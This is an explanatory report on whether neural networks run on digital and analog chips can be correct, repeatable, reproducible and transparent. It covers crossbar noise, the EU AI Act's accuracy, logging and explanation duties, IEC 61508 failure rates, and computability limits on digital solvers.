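# Trustworthy neural computation on digital and analog hardware

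## How digital and analog hardware run a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Most people run neural networks on digital chips, which represent every number as a string of ones and zeros. A smaller group of engineers builds analog chips, which represent a number directly as a voltage, a current or the brightness of a light beam. Analog chips could use much less energy, but they make small errors that differ from chip to chip and sometimes from one second to the next. People who rely on a computed decision want to know that it is right and that the same machine would reach it again tomorrow, and they may want to see what produced it. How well each kind of hardware can meet these needs depends on how it does arithmetic.

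A neural network's weights are arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of input numbers by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple fixed function (a common one replaces every negative sum with zero). The results go to the next layer. In an image classifier, the first list holds the brightness of each pixel and the last holds one score per category, known as a logit. The network outputs the category with the highest logit. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, and inference runs the trained network on new inputs. Nearly all the computation in both is the multiply-and-add step, called matrix-vector multiplication because a layer's weights form a table (a matrix) and its inputs a list (a vector). Even a small network can have large matrices. In *RACE-AIMC*, Yousuf and Lueker-Boden (2026) simulated analog chips running a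 small classifier that sorts pictures into ten categories, and its last two layers alone hold about 527,000 weights.

### Symbols that get restored and magnitudes that do not

In *Analog Computation and Representation*, Maley (2020) distinguishes digital from analog computers by how they represent numbers. Maley, a philosopher, uses the number 29 as an example in a shorter essay. In binary, 29 is 11101, so a digital computer needs five circuit elements, at 5, 5, 5, 0 and 5 volts, while an analog computer needs one element, at 29 volts. To add two numbers, a digital computer adds place by place and carries, as children learn to do on paper, while an analog computer adds two voltages. If currents represent the numbers, joining two wires is enough to add them. A digital adder needs between 6 and 28 transistors per bit, according to *AnalogNet* (2020), a paper on image sensors that run neural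 networks.

The extra transistors in a digital circuit let each gate remove small errors in its input. If the input has dropped from 5 volts to 4.7, the gate still puts out 5 volts, so the error does not reach the next gate. *Analog synthetic biology* (Sarpeshkar, 2014), which compares the two styles of computation in living cells, lists among their basic differences that digital systems restore the signal at each stage and analog systems do not. In an analog circuit, 28.9 volts is a valid way to represent 28.9, so the circuit cannot tell when it should have been 29. The next stage computes with 28.9 and adds an error of its own. If ten stages each multiply by 1 percent too much, the final value is about 10 percent too high. If the errors have random signs, they partly cancel, and the typical total error is nearer 3 percent. Digital machines also make errors, because they round results to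 a fixed number of digits, but a rounded result is still an allowed symbol, so the following gates pass it on unchanged.

An analog computer can represent numbers in discrete steps, as Lewis showed in *Analog and Digital* (1971). It is therefore not quite right to equate analog with "continuous" and digital with "discrete", as many writers do. Suppose a user enters the number 137 into an analog computer by setting a resistor to 137 ohms. The resistor may have a contact that slides smoothly along a wire, or a switch that adds one-ohm resistors one at a time. The switch makes the inputs discrete, but it would be odd to call the machine digital. Maley adds historical examples, such as a rotating switch that made a voltage jump from one value to another inside an analog computer. He defines a representation as analog when the amount of some physical property steadily increases (or steadily decreases)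 with the quantity it represents, to within some resolution. By this definition, the second hand of a clock is analog whether it sweeps or ticks.

Not everyone accepts this. Papayannopoulos, whom Maley cites as an opponent, would count two smoothly turning wheels as analog and wheels that move in steps, held by the teeth of gears, as digital. Some engineers use "analog" differently again. *Analog Computing for the 21st Century* (2023) ties it to building an electrical model, or analogue, of the problem, whatever form the values take. Lewis's account of the digital side is probably the most useful part of this literature for questions of trust. In a digital machine, each element takes one of a few values, and the underlying voltage stays well away from the points where one value turns into the next. This gap between the allowed values makes restoration possible, but a magnitude that moves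 in steps may not have one.

### One layer on a processor and on a crossbar

For each of its outputs $y_j$, a layer has to compute

$$y_j = \sum_i w_{ij} x_i,$$

where the $x_i$ are the inputs and the $w_{ij}$ the weights.

A digital processor computes each weighted sum in a loop. It fetches a weight and an input from memory, multiplies them with logic gates, adds the product to a running total, rounds where necessary, and repeats with the next pair. Modern chips run thousands of these loops in parallel, and because of the rounding, the last digits of a total can depend on the order of the additions. Since a digital machine reuses the same multiplier for many weights, it can run a bigger network by taking longer, given enough memory, whereas an analog machine, as *Reconfigurable Analog Computers* (2025) points out, has to grow physically with the problem.

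Analog in-memory computing avoids fetching weights from memory. The chip contains a crossbar, a grid of row and column wires with a small memory device at every crossing. Each device has an adjustable conductance (how easily current flows through it, measured in siemens), which represents a weight. Conductance cannot be negative, so Yousuf and Lueker-Boden use a pair of devices for each weight and take the difference between their conductances.

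Once the weights are in place, the multiplication goes as follows. A digital-to-analog converter turns each input $x_i$ into a voltage $V_i$ on its row. By Ohm's law, the device where row $i$ meets column $j$ passes a current equal to its conductance times that voltage, $G_{ij}V_i$, and this is the product. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that flow into a column wire add up, so the column delivers

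$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i,$$

which is the sum the layer needs. An analog-to-digital converter at the end of the column turns the current back into digits. All the columns do this at the same moment, and no weight has moved anywhere.

Designers often restrict the devices to a fixed set of conductances, but this brings them closer to digital only if neighbouring levels can be told apart. Yousuf and Lueker-Boden simulate 256 levels between 133 and 233 microsiemens, which puts neighbouring levels about 0.4 microsiemens apart. The read noise (the random variation between readings of the same device) ranges from 1.0 to 10 microsiemens across their six simulated chips. Neighbouring levels therefore cannot be reliably distinguished from one reading, so for the purposes of this report the devices are still analog. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues,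 2026) describes designs that keep to about 16 levels to leave a margin for reading. Over the same range, those levels would lie almost 7 microsiemens apart, which would bring the device closer to digital.

The converters make nearly every analog AI chip a hybrid. Digital circuits usually also store the results between layers and control the timing. In the system that Yousuf and Lueker-Boden model, the early layers run digitally and only the last two run on the crossbar. According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), most of the analog machines that people actually built were also hybrids. Sarpeshkar, in *Analog Versus Digital*, proposed that the most efficient computer would combine analog and digital computation.

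Ulmann and colleagues report that in networks with many layers, converters can take more energy and chip area than the analog computation itself. Engineers call this problem the "ADC wall" (for analog-to-digital converter). Hardware can avoid it by keeping signals analog between layers and digitising only the final output, but then each layer's errors pass directly into the next. Converters between layers prevent further noise from entering on the way to the next layer, but if an error is already larger than one converter step, the digital output will be wrong.

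Analog hardware also includes photonic chips and integrator-based machines. Photonic chips carry numbers in light, and one of their main current uses is speeding up AI. Integrator-based machines connect circuits that accumulate their input over time, so that the voltages follow a differential equation. For instance, if such a circuit receives its own output $x$ multiplied by $-\lambda$ as input, the voltage follows $\dot{x} = -\lambda x$ and decays exponentially.

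Engineers accept these drawbacks mainly to save energy. A digital chip uses a lot of energy moving weights between memory and processor, and at scale, inference can account for more than 90 percent of a network's total energy and cost, according to figures cited by Ulmann and colleagues. Companies are now building the hardware. In 2026 the German firm anabrid, which employs several of the review's authors, was testing a fully reconfigurable analog computer on a single chip. The same year, the Chinese developer Anatrix unveiled the AX100, a chip for solving matrix equations. The speed figures that Global Times reported for it come from the company's own tests.

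### Two small errors and a reversed decision

A simple network might have two weights, 0.5 and −0.3, and output yes if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds 0.27. For inputs of 1.0 and 0.8, a digital processor computes 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.26, so the output is no.

On a crossbar with the conductance range above, where 0.3 volts represents an input of 1.0, the larger weight, 0.5, uses the whole range. Its two devices are set to 233 and 133 microsiemens, a difference of 100. The devices for −0.3 are set to 133 and 193 microsiemens, a difference of −60. With 0.3 volts on the first row and 0.24 volts on the second, the positive column carries 101.82 microamperes and the negative column carries 86.22. The difference is 15.6 microamperes. Since 30 microamperes represents 0.5, the output is again 0.26.

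A small error in writing the weights could make the differences 102 and −58, so that the chip holds weights of 0.51 and −0.29. The current then rises to 16.68 microamperes and the sum to 0.278, so the answer is yes. An 8-bit converter covering −1 to 1 has steps of about 0.008, so it would record this change but could not remove it.

The two errors changed the answer because they happened to shift the sum in the same direction. If the second weight had been off in the other direction, at −0.31, the sum would have been 0.262 and the answer would still have been no. In general, errors $\delta_i$ in the weights shift the sum by $\sum_i \delta_i x_i$. For $n$ inputs of about 1 and independent errors of size $\delta$, the typical shift is $\delta\sqrt{n}$ and the largest possible shift is $\delta n$. A layer with 2,048 inputs and errors of 0.01 would typically be off by about 0.45, but could be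 off by about 20.

*When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for the most harmful combination of weight errors, with each error kept within the bounds that a checked writing procedure can enforce. On representative networks, the search found combinations that made nearly every answer wrong. Random sampling found nothing close to as harmful, even after 100,000 runs. Such combinations may be exceedingly rare, according to the paper, and the result does not show how often they occur. But it does mean that good average accuracy across simulated chips is weak evidence about the worst chip that could leave a factory.

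### Loaded weights and learned weights

The intended weights in the example, 0.5 and −0.3, come from a reference model, which is the exact digital list of weights that the chip is meant to implement. Engineers train the network in software and then write the list into the devices. The programming error is the difference between each intended weight and the written one, and it has a definite size because the list specifies the intended weight exactly.

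A reference model also makes it possible to correct some of a chip's errors. Yousuf and Lueker-Boden run 3,000 images through both the simulated chip and the digital original, take the average difference for each logit, and subtract it from the chip's later outputs. This removes the chip's lasting bias, but not noise that changes from one reading to the next.

Ulmann and colleagues doubt that loading the weights is enough. They think a network has to be trained, or at least fine-tuned, on the particular system that will run it, because the written weights differ too much from the intended ones. The need for this must depend on the hardware. In the *RACE-AIMC* simulations, the mildest chip reached 81.0 percent accuracy with the bias correction and no retraining, compared with 81.4 percent for the digital original, though only two layers were in analog form. Averaging the outputs of all six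 simulated chips, including the harsh ones, lowered accuracy to 75.3 percent.

The other route is to train the network on the chip itself. In equilibrium propagation, one of the methods Ulmann and colleagues describe, the network is a circuit that settles into a state of minimum energy for each input. It settles once with its outputs free, then again while a weak force nudges the outputs towards the desired answer. Each weight changes according to the difference between the squared voltage drops across its device in the two states. Because the circuit's flaws are present during training, the learned weights can make up for them.

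This kind of learning never has a reference model. No particular device is supposed to hold 0.5, for example, because the right value is whatever works on that chip alongside the neighbouring devices. The field calls this "mortal computation", meaning that the learned solution is specific to one piece of hardware and is lost when that hardware fails. A chip that engineers load and then fine-tune is an intermediate case. Its digital list records the starting values, but not what the devices are supposed to hold after fine-tuning.

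### Correct, repeatable, reproducible, transparent

People who call a computer trustworthy may mean several things, and the two-weight network is enough to pull them apart.

Correctness can mean agreement with the reference model or agreement with the facts. A chip that outputs 0.278 departs from its reference model, but its answer may still be true if the reference model was wrong about that case. The 81.0 and 81.4 percent above measure agreement with the facts. They show that the simulated chip was right almost as often as the digital original, but not how often the two gave different answers for the same picture. A chip that learned in place has no reference model, so its correctness can only be checked against the facts.

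Repeatability means that a machine gives the same output each time it runs the same input. A chip whose weights stay fixed at 0.51 and −0.29 is perfectly repeatable, even though its sum is wrong every time. Read noise reduces repeatability. If the sums scatter around 0.278 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, about one run in five falls below the threshold and the answer changes back to no. Drift, the slow change of a stored weight after writing, reduces repeatability over longer periods.

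Reproducibility means that a different machine, or another party, gets the same output from the same model and input. A second chip whose stored weights were off in the opposite directions, at 0.49 and −0.31, would output 0.242, so two chips loaded from the same list of weights can produce different decisions about the same person, even if each chip consistently repeats its own result. Bitwise reproducibility, the strictest form, requires every bit of the output to match. Two digital machines that output 0.26 and 0.2600001 fail this test even though they reach the same decision.

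Algorithmic transparency is the requirement that the factors that determine an algorithm's result be visible to the people concerned. Suppose the operator of the two-weight network publishes the weights and the threshold. Anyone can then check by hand that the inputs 1.0 and 0.8 should produce a no. The analog chip output yes because each weight was off by two microsiemens, and those errors appear on no published list. Such hidden factors are less likely on a digital chip. Even there, publishing the weights does little to explain a result, since someone who had read all 527,000 numbers in those last two layers would not know why the network classified a picture of a dog as a cat.

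## What laws and standards ask of a computing system

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these demands duties for companies. Its detailed technical requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of what people use it for, such as hiring, education, credit assessment or law enforcement, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, but some fall on the deployer, which uses it, such as a bank that buys a credit-scoring system from a software company.

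The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers would use to comply were late. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* (ai-act-law.eu) lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Moving an existing system from a digital chip to an analog one might count as a significant change, but the text does not settle this.

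The right to an explanation applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, because legislators did not postpone the part of the Act that contains it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

### Declared errors and recorded causes

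Hardware could affect compliance with five provisions of the EU AI Act (European Commission online edition): Article 12 on record-keeping, Article 13 on transparency to deployers, Article 15 on accuracy and robustness, Article 86 on the right to an explanation, and Annex IV on technical documentation. Some require the provider to declare how often the system errs, and others require a record or an explanation of what it did, but none requires exact outputs.

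Article 15 is mainly about declared error levels. A high-risk system must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must state that level and how it was measured in the instructions for use. A guide to *Article 15* from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, lists documented accuracy, error rates and limits among the evidence of compliance. The mildest chip that Yousuf and Lueker-Boden simulated and its digital original could each go on sale with its own accuracy figure, if that level is appropriate for the task. The provider would not have to show that the two agree on any given picture.

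The article also requires systems to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". "Those respects" refers to the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. On this reading, a chip that classifies 81 percent of pictures correctly every month complies, even if read noise changes its answer for the same picture from day to day. Drift is a bigger problem because it can lower accuracy, and the provider would have to keep correcting the drift.

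A harder clause for analog hardware requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that occur within them. Read noise and programming errors plausibly count as inconsistencies. If "as possible" means as possible for that type of chip, correcting the lasting bias and running several chips side by side might be enough, since the article mentions redundancy as a way to achieve robustness. If it means as possible with any hardware on the market, a regulator could ask why the provider did not use a digital chip. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions. The Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which may eventually narrow down what the clause requires.

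Article 13 is quite workable for a well-characterised analog chip. The provider must tell deployers what accuracy to expect and which foreseeable circumstances could affect it. For an analog chip, one such circumstance is the time since the weights were last written. The instructions must also give the system's expected lifetime and any necessary maintenance, including how often to do it, so they could include a schedule for rewriting drifting weights. A provider that has measured its chip's noise carefully could supply this information more easily than one that has never tested its digital system under realistic conditions.

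Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must include a description of the hardware on which the system is "intended to run", the expected quality of the output, the metrics used in testing, and dated and signed test reports. It must also describe any trade-offs the provider made in choosing technical solutions to meet the requirements, which might include giving up some accuracy to save energy. The annex does not specify how detailed the hardware description must be, or whether the provider must test each chip. This hardly matters for a digital system, since chips of the same type should behave almost identically. Analog chips vary more, so a cautious provider would report the spread between chips as well as the average.

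A chip that learned in place has no reference model to document. This may not conflict with the text of Annex IV, which requires a description of the system's general logic, its main design choices and what it is designed to optimise, but does not list the values of the weights.

Article 12 comes closer to requiring traceable causes. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, to allow "a level of traceability" that suits their purpose. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the logs must include at least the times of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* reports that logs in current systems typically also record outputs, model versions and errors. It argues that such logs are insufficient because they miss breakdowns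 between people and AI systems, such as confusion over who was responsible for what.

Analog hardware leaves another gap in such logs. The model version identifies the exact weights that produced a result on a digital chip, but only the intended weights on an analog one. If the log for the two-weight chip shows a yes, read noise may produce a no when an investigator reruns the same inputs. The log is still accurate, and Article 12 does not require a rerun to match it. But to let investigators find the cause, an operator would have to log more, such as which chip ran the computation and its latest calibration readings.

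Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. A deployer could usually meet this standard without knowing the state of every device on a chip. But when a chip's errors reverse a decision, as in the two-weight example, an honest explanation would have to add that the score was too close to the threshold for the chip to place it reliably on either side. Article 86 does not rule out this explanation, but giving it would provide the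 person with good grounds for a challenge.

### Failure rates in safety engineering

Safety engineers have long accepted hardware that sometimes fails, as long as they can state how often. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For a function that runs continuously, the lowest level allows at most an average of one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the highest allows one per 100 million hours.

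These limits imply a noise requirement for an analog chip. A chip that makes ten decisions per second makes 36,000 per hour. If every decision that noise reverses is dangerous, the lowest level allows about one reversal in 3.6 billion decisions. If the noise is normally distributed, the sum must stay at least 6.2 standard deviations from the threshold. In the two-weight example, the standard deviation was 0.01, so the sum would need a margin of 0.062, but its margin was only 0.008. A design could still reach the lowest level by averaging many readings or by passing close cases to a digital processor.

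Proving a low failure rate by testing alone would be slow. To show with 95 percent confidence that a chip fails less than once per 100,000 hours, engineers would need about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, of operation without a failure. They could run 34 chips for a year instead, but this works only if the chips are alike.

The numerical limits in IEC 61508 apply to random hardware failures, such as a component wearing out. The standard treats design faults, including all software faults, as systematic failures, because they recur whenever the same conditions recur. It controls them by prescribing development and testing methods, not by setting a permitted rate. A network's learned mistakes would also count as systematic, on both digital and analog hardware. Errors in programming analog chips fit neither category well, since they vary randomly from chip to chip but stay the same on each chip.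 The standard is a good precedent for tolerating measured noise, but it offers less help with a network that misclassifies a fifth of its images.

The Omnibus brings the AI Act into some of the industries that work with permitted failure rates. When the EU adopts new aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The European Parliament and Council also instructed the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Regulators in these fields will have to decide how a phrase like "appropriate level" relates to a permitted number of failures per hour.

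### From legal demands to a property of machines

Some mathematicians want to replace such phrases with something provable. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024), in *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints*, start from three notions in the policy debate. Algorithmic transparency, in their version, extends to legislators, operators, users and anyone else affected. Algorithmic accountability concerns who is responsible when an algorithm's decision causes harm, especially when the decision seems faulty. The right to explanation entitles an affected person to know all the relevant factors in a decision and the form each took in that case.

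They treat transparency as the basis of both explanation and accountability. An explanation applies transparency to one person's case, since a person can be told which factors counted only if those factors are visible. They argue that accountability also depends on transparency, because nobody can assign responsibility for a decision without understanding how it was made. They therefore concentrate on transparency and express it as a mathematical condition, roughly that the computing machine can deliver a correct answer with a known margin of error for every allowed input.

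Explanation follows easily from transparency, given how the two are defined, but the link to accountability is less certain. A law can make the provider liable for any harm its product causes, whatever happened inside the product, so the injured person does not need to trace the cause. Tracing matters more when several companies are involved. If one company trained the network and another made the analog chip, a court may need to know whether the weights were bad or the chip changed them.

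In *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) use computability (whether a type of machine could solve a problem in principle, given unlimited time and memory) as a "surrogate for potential legal demands". They conclude that where a problem is not computable on a digital machine, requirements such as transparency and the right to explanation "may be impossible to satisfy on digital hardware".

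One objection is that the Act's transparency requirements concern documentation and understanding, not computability. Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret an output and use it appropriately. Article 86 requires an explanation of the main elements of a decision, while the mathematicians' version requires every relevant factor. A provider could meet both articles with a system that sometimes gives wrong answers, if it documents the errors and deployers know how to handle them. A rejected applicant may also be unable to understand a decision made by a computable network.

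Boche and colleagues call the notion of trustworthiness in their AI Act paper "rather strict" and note that other notions are easier to put into practice. In the earlier paper, Boche and colleagues accept that their approach is not the only way to judge whether an algorithm is trustworthy, and that people may use AI systems that fail the test, provided they acknowledge the drawbacks. Self-driving cars, for instance, could win acceptance by causing fewer accidents than human drivers, though the lack of guarantees might cause liability problems.

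They say their condition mainly secures integrity, meaning that the machine does not itself interfere with the result it is supposed to compute. This is narrower than legal transparency but still relevant to it, because if the hardware changes the result, the documentation describes a different computation from the one that took place. So it seems best to read their results as being about whether hard guarantees are possible, not whether a system would be legal.

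### Four questions that tests can answer

The legal texts, the safety standard and the mathematics have different aims, but together they raise four questions that apply to any chip, digital or analog.

- Is the error bounded? The provider should be able to state how far an output can be from the reference model's, or how often the answer is wrong, and whether this limit holds for every input and every chip or only on average.
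- Does the result repeat? The simplest test is to run the same input many times on one chip, then again months later, and then on other chips of the same type. The Act does not clearly require any of these, but without them a log entry is hard to confirm.
- Can the causes be inspected? This means reading out the values that actually produced the result, including the weights as they stood at the time. Whether anyone can understand those values is a further matter, and Article 86 depends on it more than on the readout.
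- Can a third party check? An outsider should be able to confirm the first three answers without relying on the provider's word. The amended Act lets authorities that protect fundamental rights request a system's documentation, but a signed test report is only as good as the agreement between the tested chip and the one in use. The Act's new list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems sorts those systems by product, biometric use and AI technique. It has no code for the kind of chip, so a body could qualify to assess image classifiers without ever having tested an analog one.

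## Proofs about the limits of digital machines

For some problems, mathematicians have proved that no program can guarantee a bound on a digital machine's error for every input. Their proofs concern Turing machines, the mathematical model of a digital computer that Alan Turing introduced in 1936. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules, without error and with as much time and memory as it needs. A faster or better-built digital chip therefore cannot do a task that is impossible for a Turing machine.

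### Real numbers as lists of fractions

A Turing machine can store a fraction exactly, as a pair of whole numbers, but it cannot store all the digits of π. Instead, it uses a program that produces approximations on request. When the machine asks for accuracy $k$, the program returns a fraction $r_k$ with

$$|r_k - x| \le 2^{-k}.$$

The list $r_1, r_2, r_3, \ldots$ is a representation of $x$, and $x$ is a computable number if some program can produce such a list. Every computable number has many representations. For example, the tolerance for $k = 9$ is 1/512, so $r_9$ in a representation of π could be either 22/7 or 3.14. Numbers such as π and √2 are computable, but most real numbers are not, because there are only as many programs as whole numbers, and there are far more real numbers.

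A function $f$ is Borel-Turing computable, or computable for short, if one program turns every representation of every computable $x$ into a representation of $f(x)$. For example, to compute $3x$ to within $2^{-k}$, the program reads $x$ to within $2^{-(k+2)}$ and multiplies by 3, which leaves an error of at most $\frac{3}{4} \cdot 2^{-k}$. The user chooses the error bound, and the program calculates how accurate the input has to be. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022), in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware*, contrast this with classical approximation theory, which only concerns whether a good approximation exists. Computability also requires that a machine can find the approximation in finitely many steps and guarantee a bound on its error.

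Several of the theorems below use a weaker notion, Banach-Mazur computability, which only requires that a function turn computable sequences of numbers into computable sequences. A single-valued function that fails this test is not computable in any other reasonable sense, so a proof of non-computability is stronger when it uses the weaker notion. Under either notion, computable functions are continuous on the computable numbers.

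### The formal definition of transparency

In their 2024 paper on transparency, Boche and colleagues call an implementation transparent if the machine does not alter the function the algorithm is meant to compute. On a Turing machine, this means that the outcome depends on the number $x$ and not on its representation. If a program gave one answer when π was represented by a sequence of approximations starting with 22/7, and a different answer when the sequence started with 3.14, the result would depend on something outside the problem. The condition also covers constants inside the algorithm, so a program for $ax + b$ must give the same outcome for every representation of $a$ and $b$.

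The next result is that a transparent implementation of $f$ exists exactly when $f$ is computable. If two representations of the same $x$ lead to different outcomes, at least one outcome is not $f(x)$, so the program does not compute $f$. Conversely, a program that computes $f$ must, by definition, produce $f(x)$ from every representation of $x$.

The theorem is therefore close to a restatement of the definitions, and it is substantive mainly because it requires the program to compute $f$. A program that outputs 7 for every input is consistent across representations, but it computes only that constant function. The paper describes transparency in this sense as a minimum requirement, since a neural network that meets it can still be too complicated for anyone to understand.

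### Why a program cannot confirm that a number is zero

Suppose a program has to output yes if $x$ is zero and no otherwise, and the approximations it receives are 0, 0, 0 and so on. After a hundred of them, $x$ must lie within $2^{-100}$ of zero, so it could be zero or $2^{-101}$. If the program answers yes at this point, it will also answer yes for $2^{-101}$, because the first hundred approximations of that number can be zeros too. Reading more approximations before answering only makes the wrongly answered numbers smaller. A program can read only finitely many approximations before it answers, so it either gets some tiny number wrong or never answers when $x$ is zero.

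A program can confirm that any nonzero number is nonzero. If $x$ is 0.001, for example, the eleventh approximation must be at least 0.00051, and the tolerance is then about 0.00049, so $x$ must be positive. On zero, the same program runs forever. The set of nonzero numbers is therefore called semi-decidable, which means that a program can confirm every member but may never finish on non-members. A set is decidable if a program always finishes with the right answer. As Boche and colleagues note, no algorithm decides whether two computable real numbers are equal, although an algorithm can find the larger one if they differ. A machine can always compare two numbers that it receives as exact fractions.

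A classification threshold raises the same difficulty. The two-weight network from the first section outputs yes if its weighted sum exceeds 0.27. If the sum is 0.26, the eighth approximation is enough to show that the answer is no. If the sum is exactly 0.27, the answer is also no, but a program that receives only approximations can never confirm it. The program fails only at 0.27, because a close enough approximation settles the answer for any other sum.

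An engineer would probably get around this by allowing some tolerance. Suppose the operator accepts either answer for sums between 0.269 and 0.271. The program can then compute the sum to within 0.0005 and output yes if the approximation exceeds 0.27. It always stops, and it is right about every sum outside the tolerated range. But for a sum of 0.2701, it can output yes for one representation and no for another, so it is not transparent by the formal definition. The definition excludes a program that many engineers would consider good enough, though an applicant rejected with a score of 0.2701 might disagree with them.

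### Reconstructing an image from too few measurements

The best-known negative theorems concern inverse problems, in which a computer has to reconstruct an object from indirect measurements. In a medical scanner, $x$ is a list of $N$ unknown pixel values, and the scanner provides $m$ measurements

$$y = Ax + e,$$

where the matrix $A$ describes how the scanner measures and $e$ is noise. Measurements cost time and money, so there are usually fewer measurements than unknowns ($m < N$), and many different images would fit the data. A common solution is to choose an image with few nonzero values. Basis pursuit does this by minimising the sum of the magnitudes, $\|x\|_1$, among all images that fit the measurements to within $\varepsilon$:

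$$\min_x \|x\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|Ax - y\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the ordinary length of a list of numbers. The square-root lasso puts both aims into one sum, with a parameter $\lambda$ to balance them:

$$\min_x \; \lambda\|x\|_1 + \|Ax - y\|_2.$$

Boche and colleagues prove that no Turing machine can solve basis pursuit or the square-root lasso to whatever accuracy is requested for every matrix $A$ and every list of measurements $y$ of a given size. The result holds for every problem size with at least two unknowns and fewer measurements than unknowns. It applies to basis pursuit with any fixed $\varepsilon$ strictly between 0 and 1/4, and to the square-root lasso with any fixed rational $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 5/4. It holds even if the machine may return any one of several equally good solutions, as long as it always returns the same one for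 the same input.

They also prove that, over all inputs up to a certain size, any computable solver has a worst-case error of at least 1/4 for basis pursuit and 1/8 for the square-root lasso. These errors are large because the measurements in this set have length at most 1. The limit on input size also rules out huge numbers as the cause.

A case with one measurement and two pixels shows how the proof works. Let the measurement be 1, let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1, and let the scanner weight the pixels by $a_1$ and $a_2$. The best solution has the least total brightness that makes the weighted sum $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2$ at least 0.9. If the weights are 1 and 0.99, it puts all the brightness in the first pixel, which gives (0.9, 0). If they are 0.99 and 1, it is (0, 0.9). If both are 1, every way of dividing 0.9 between the pixels is equally good. The solution therefore jumps from one pixel to the other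 when the second weight overtakes the first, and no program can always tell whether two real numbers are equal.

One can prove this using the halting problem. Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. We number all programs and define $t_n$ as $2^{-s}$ if program $n$ stops after $s$ steps, and as 0 if it never stops. A machine can approximate $t_n$ to within $2^{-k}$ by running program $n$ for $k$ steps and returning $2^{-s}$ if the program has stopped by then, and 0 otherwise. The numbers 1 and $1 - t_n$ are therefore legitimate pixel weights.

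Suppose a general solver existed. If program $n$ stops, the first weight is larger and the solver must return (0.9, 0). If it never stops, the weights are equal and the solver returns its usual solution for that case, perhaps (0.45, 0.45). A rough value of the output would then be enough to tell whether program $n$ stops, which no algorithm can do for all programs. If the solver's usual solution for equal weights is (0.9, 0), swapping the two weights makes programs that stop give (0, 0.9) instead, and the same contradiction follows. The solutions (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are so far apart that the argument still works if the solver is off by nearly 1/4.

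The general proof, which the 2024 transparency paper outlines, also encodes a semi-decidable but undecidable set in the solver's inputs. *Limitations of Deep Learning* names two causes that must both be present, the structure of inverse problems and the structure of Turing machines. In the two-pixel case, the first cause seems at least as important as the second. If the weights are 1 and 0.999999, an image with all its brightness in the second pixel needs only about a millionth more total brightness than the optimal image. It is nearly optimal by the solver's criterion, but it lights up the wrong pixel. Arguably, the scanner did not collect enough information to tell the two images apart.

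### Why poor conditioning is not the cause

The theorem is not limited to poorly conditioned problems, in which a small change in the input greatly changes the answer. With weights of 1 and 0.99, for example, a change in the third decimal place hardly affects the solution (0.9, 0), so this case is well conditioned. Poorly conditioned problems magnify rounding errors, but the usual remedy is to compute with more digits, and a Turing machine can use any number of digits. However, the weights can be arbitrarily close to each other, so no fixed number of digits is enough for every case.

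The two-pixel solution jumps when the weights are exactly equal, so this example alone does not fully answer the suspicion. But Boche and colleagues report that one can construct sets of well-conditioned inputs on which the same limits hold.

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen had already found limits of this kind for neural networks in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (2021; journal version 2022). They describe well-conditioned problems for which accurate neural networks provably exist, but no algorithm can train one, even if it uses random numbers. According to the summary in *Limitations of Deep Learning*, for every accuracy $10^{-k}$ with $k > 2$, there are classes of inputs on which every algorithm fails to reach that accuracy.

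Their standard of success is also more generous in one respect, because an algorithm succeeds if its output is close to any correct solution, even if it would pick a different one for another representation of the same input. The failure therefore still comes from approximate inputs, and not only from the demand for a consistent choice. *Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2022) proved that some of these inverse problems are solvable on a machine that handles real numbers exactly, but no such machine exists.

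Uncomputable problems also occur outside imaging and machine learning. Earlier researchers proved similar results for the wave equation in three dimensions and for some operations in signal processing. In many of these cases, a program can handle certain inputs but not all, so users need to find out whether it can handle theirs.

### Classifiers and warning flags

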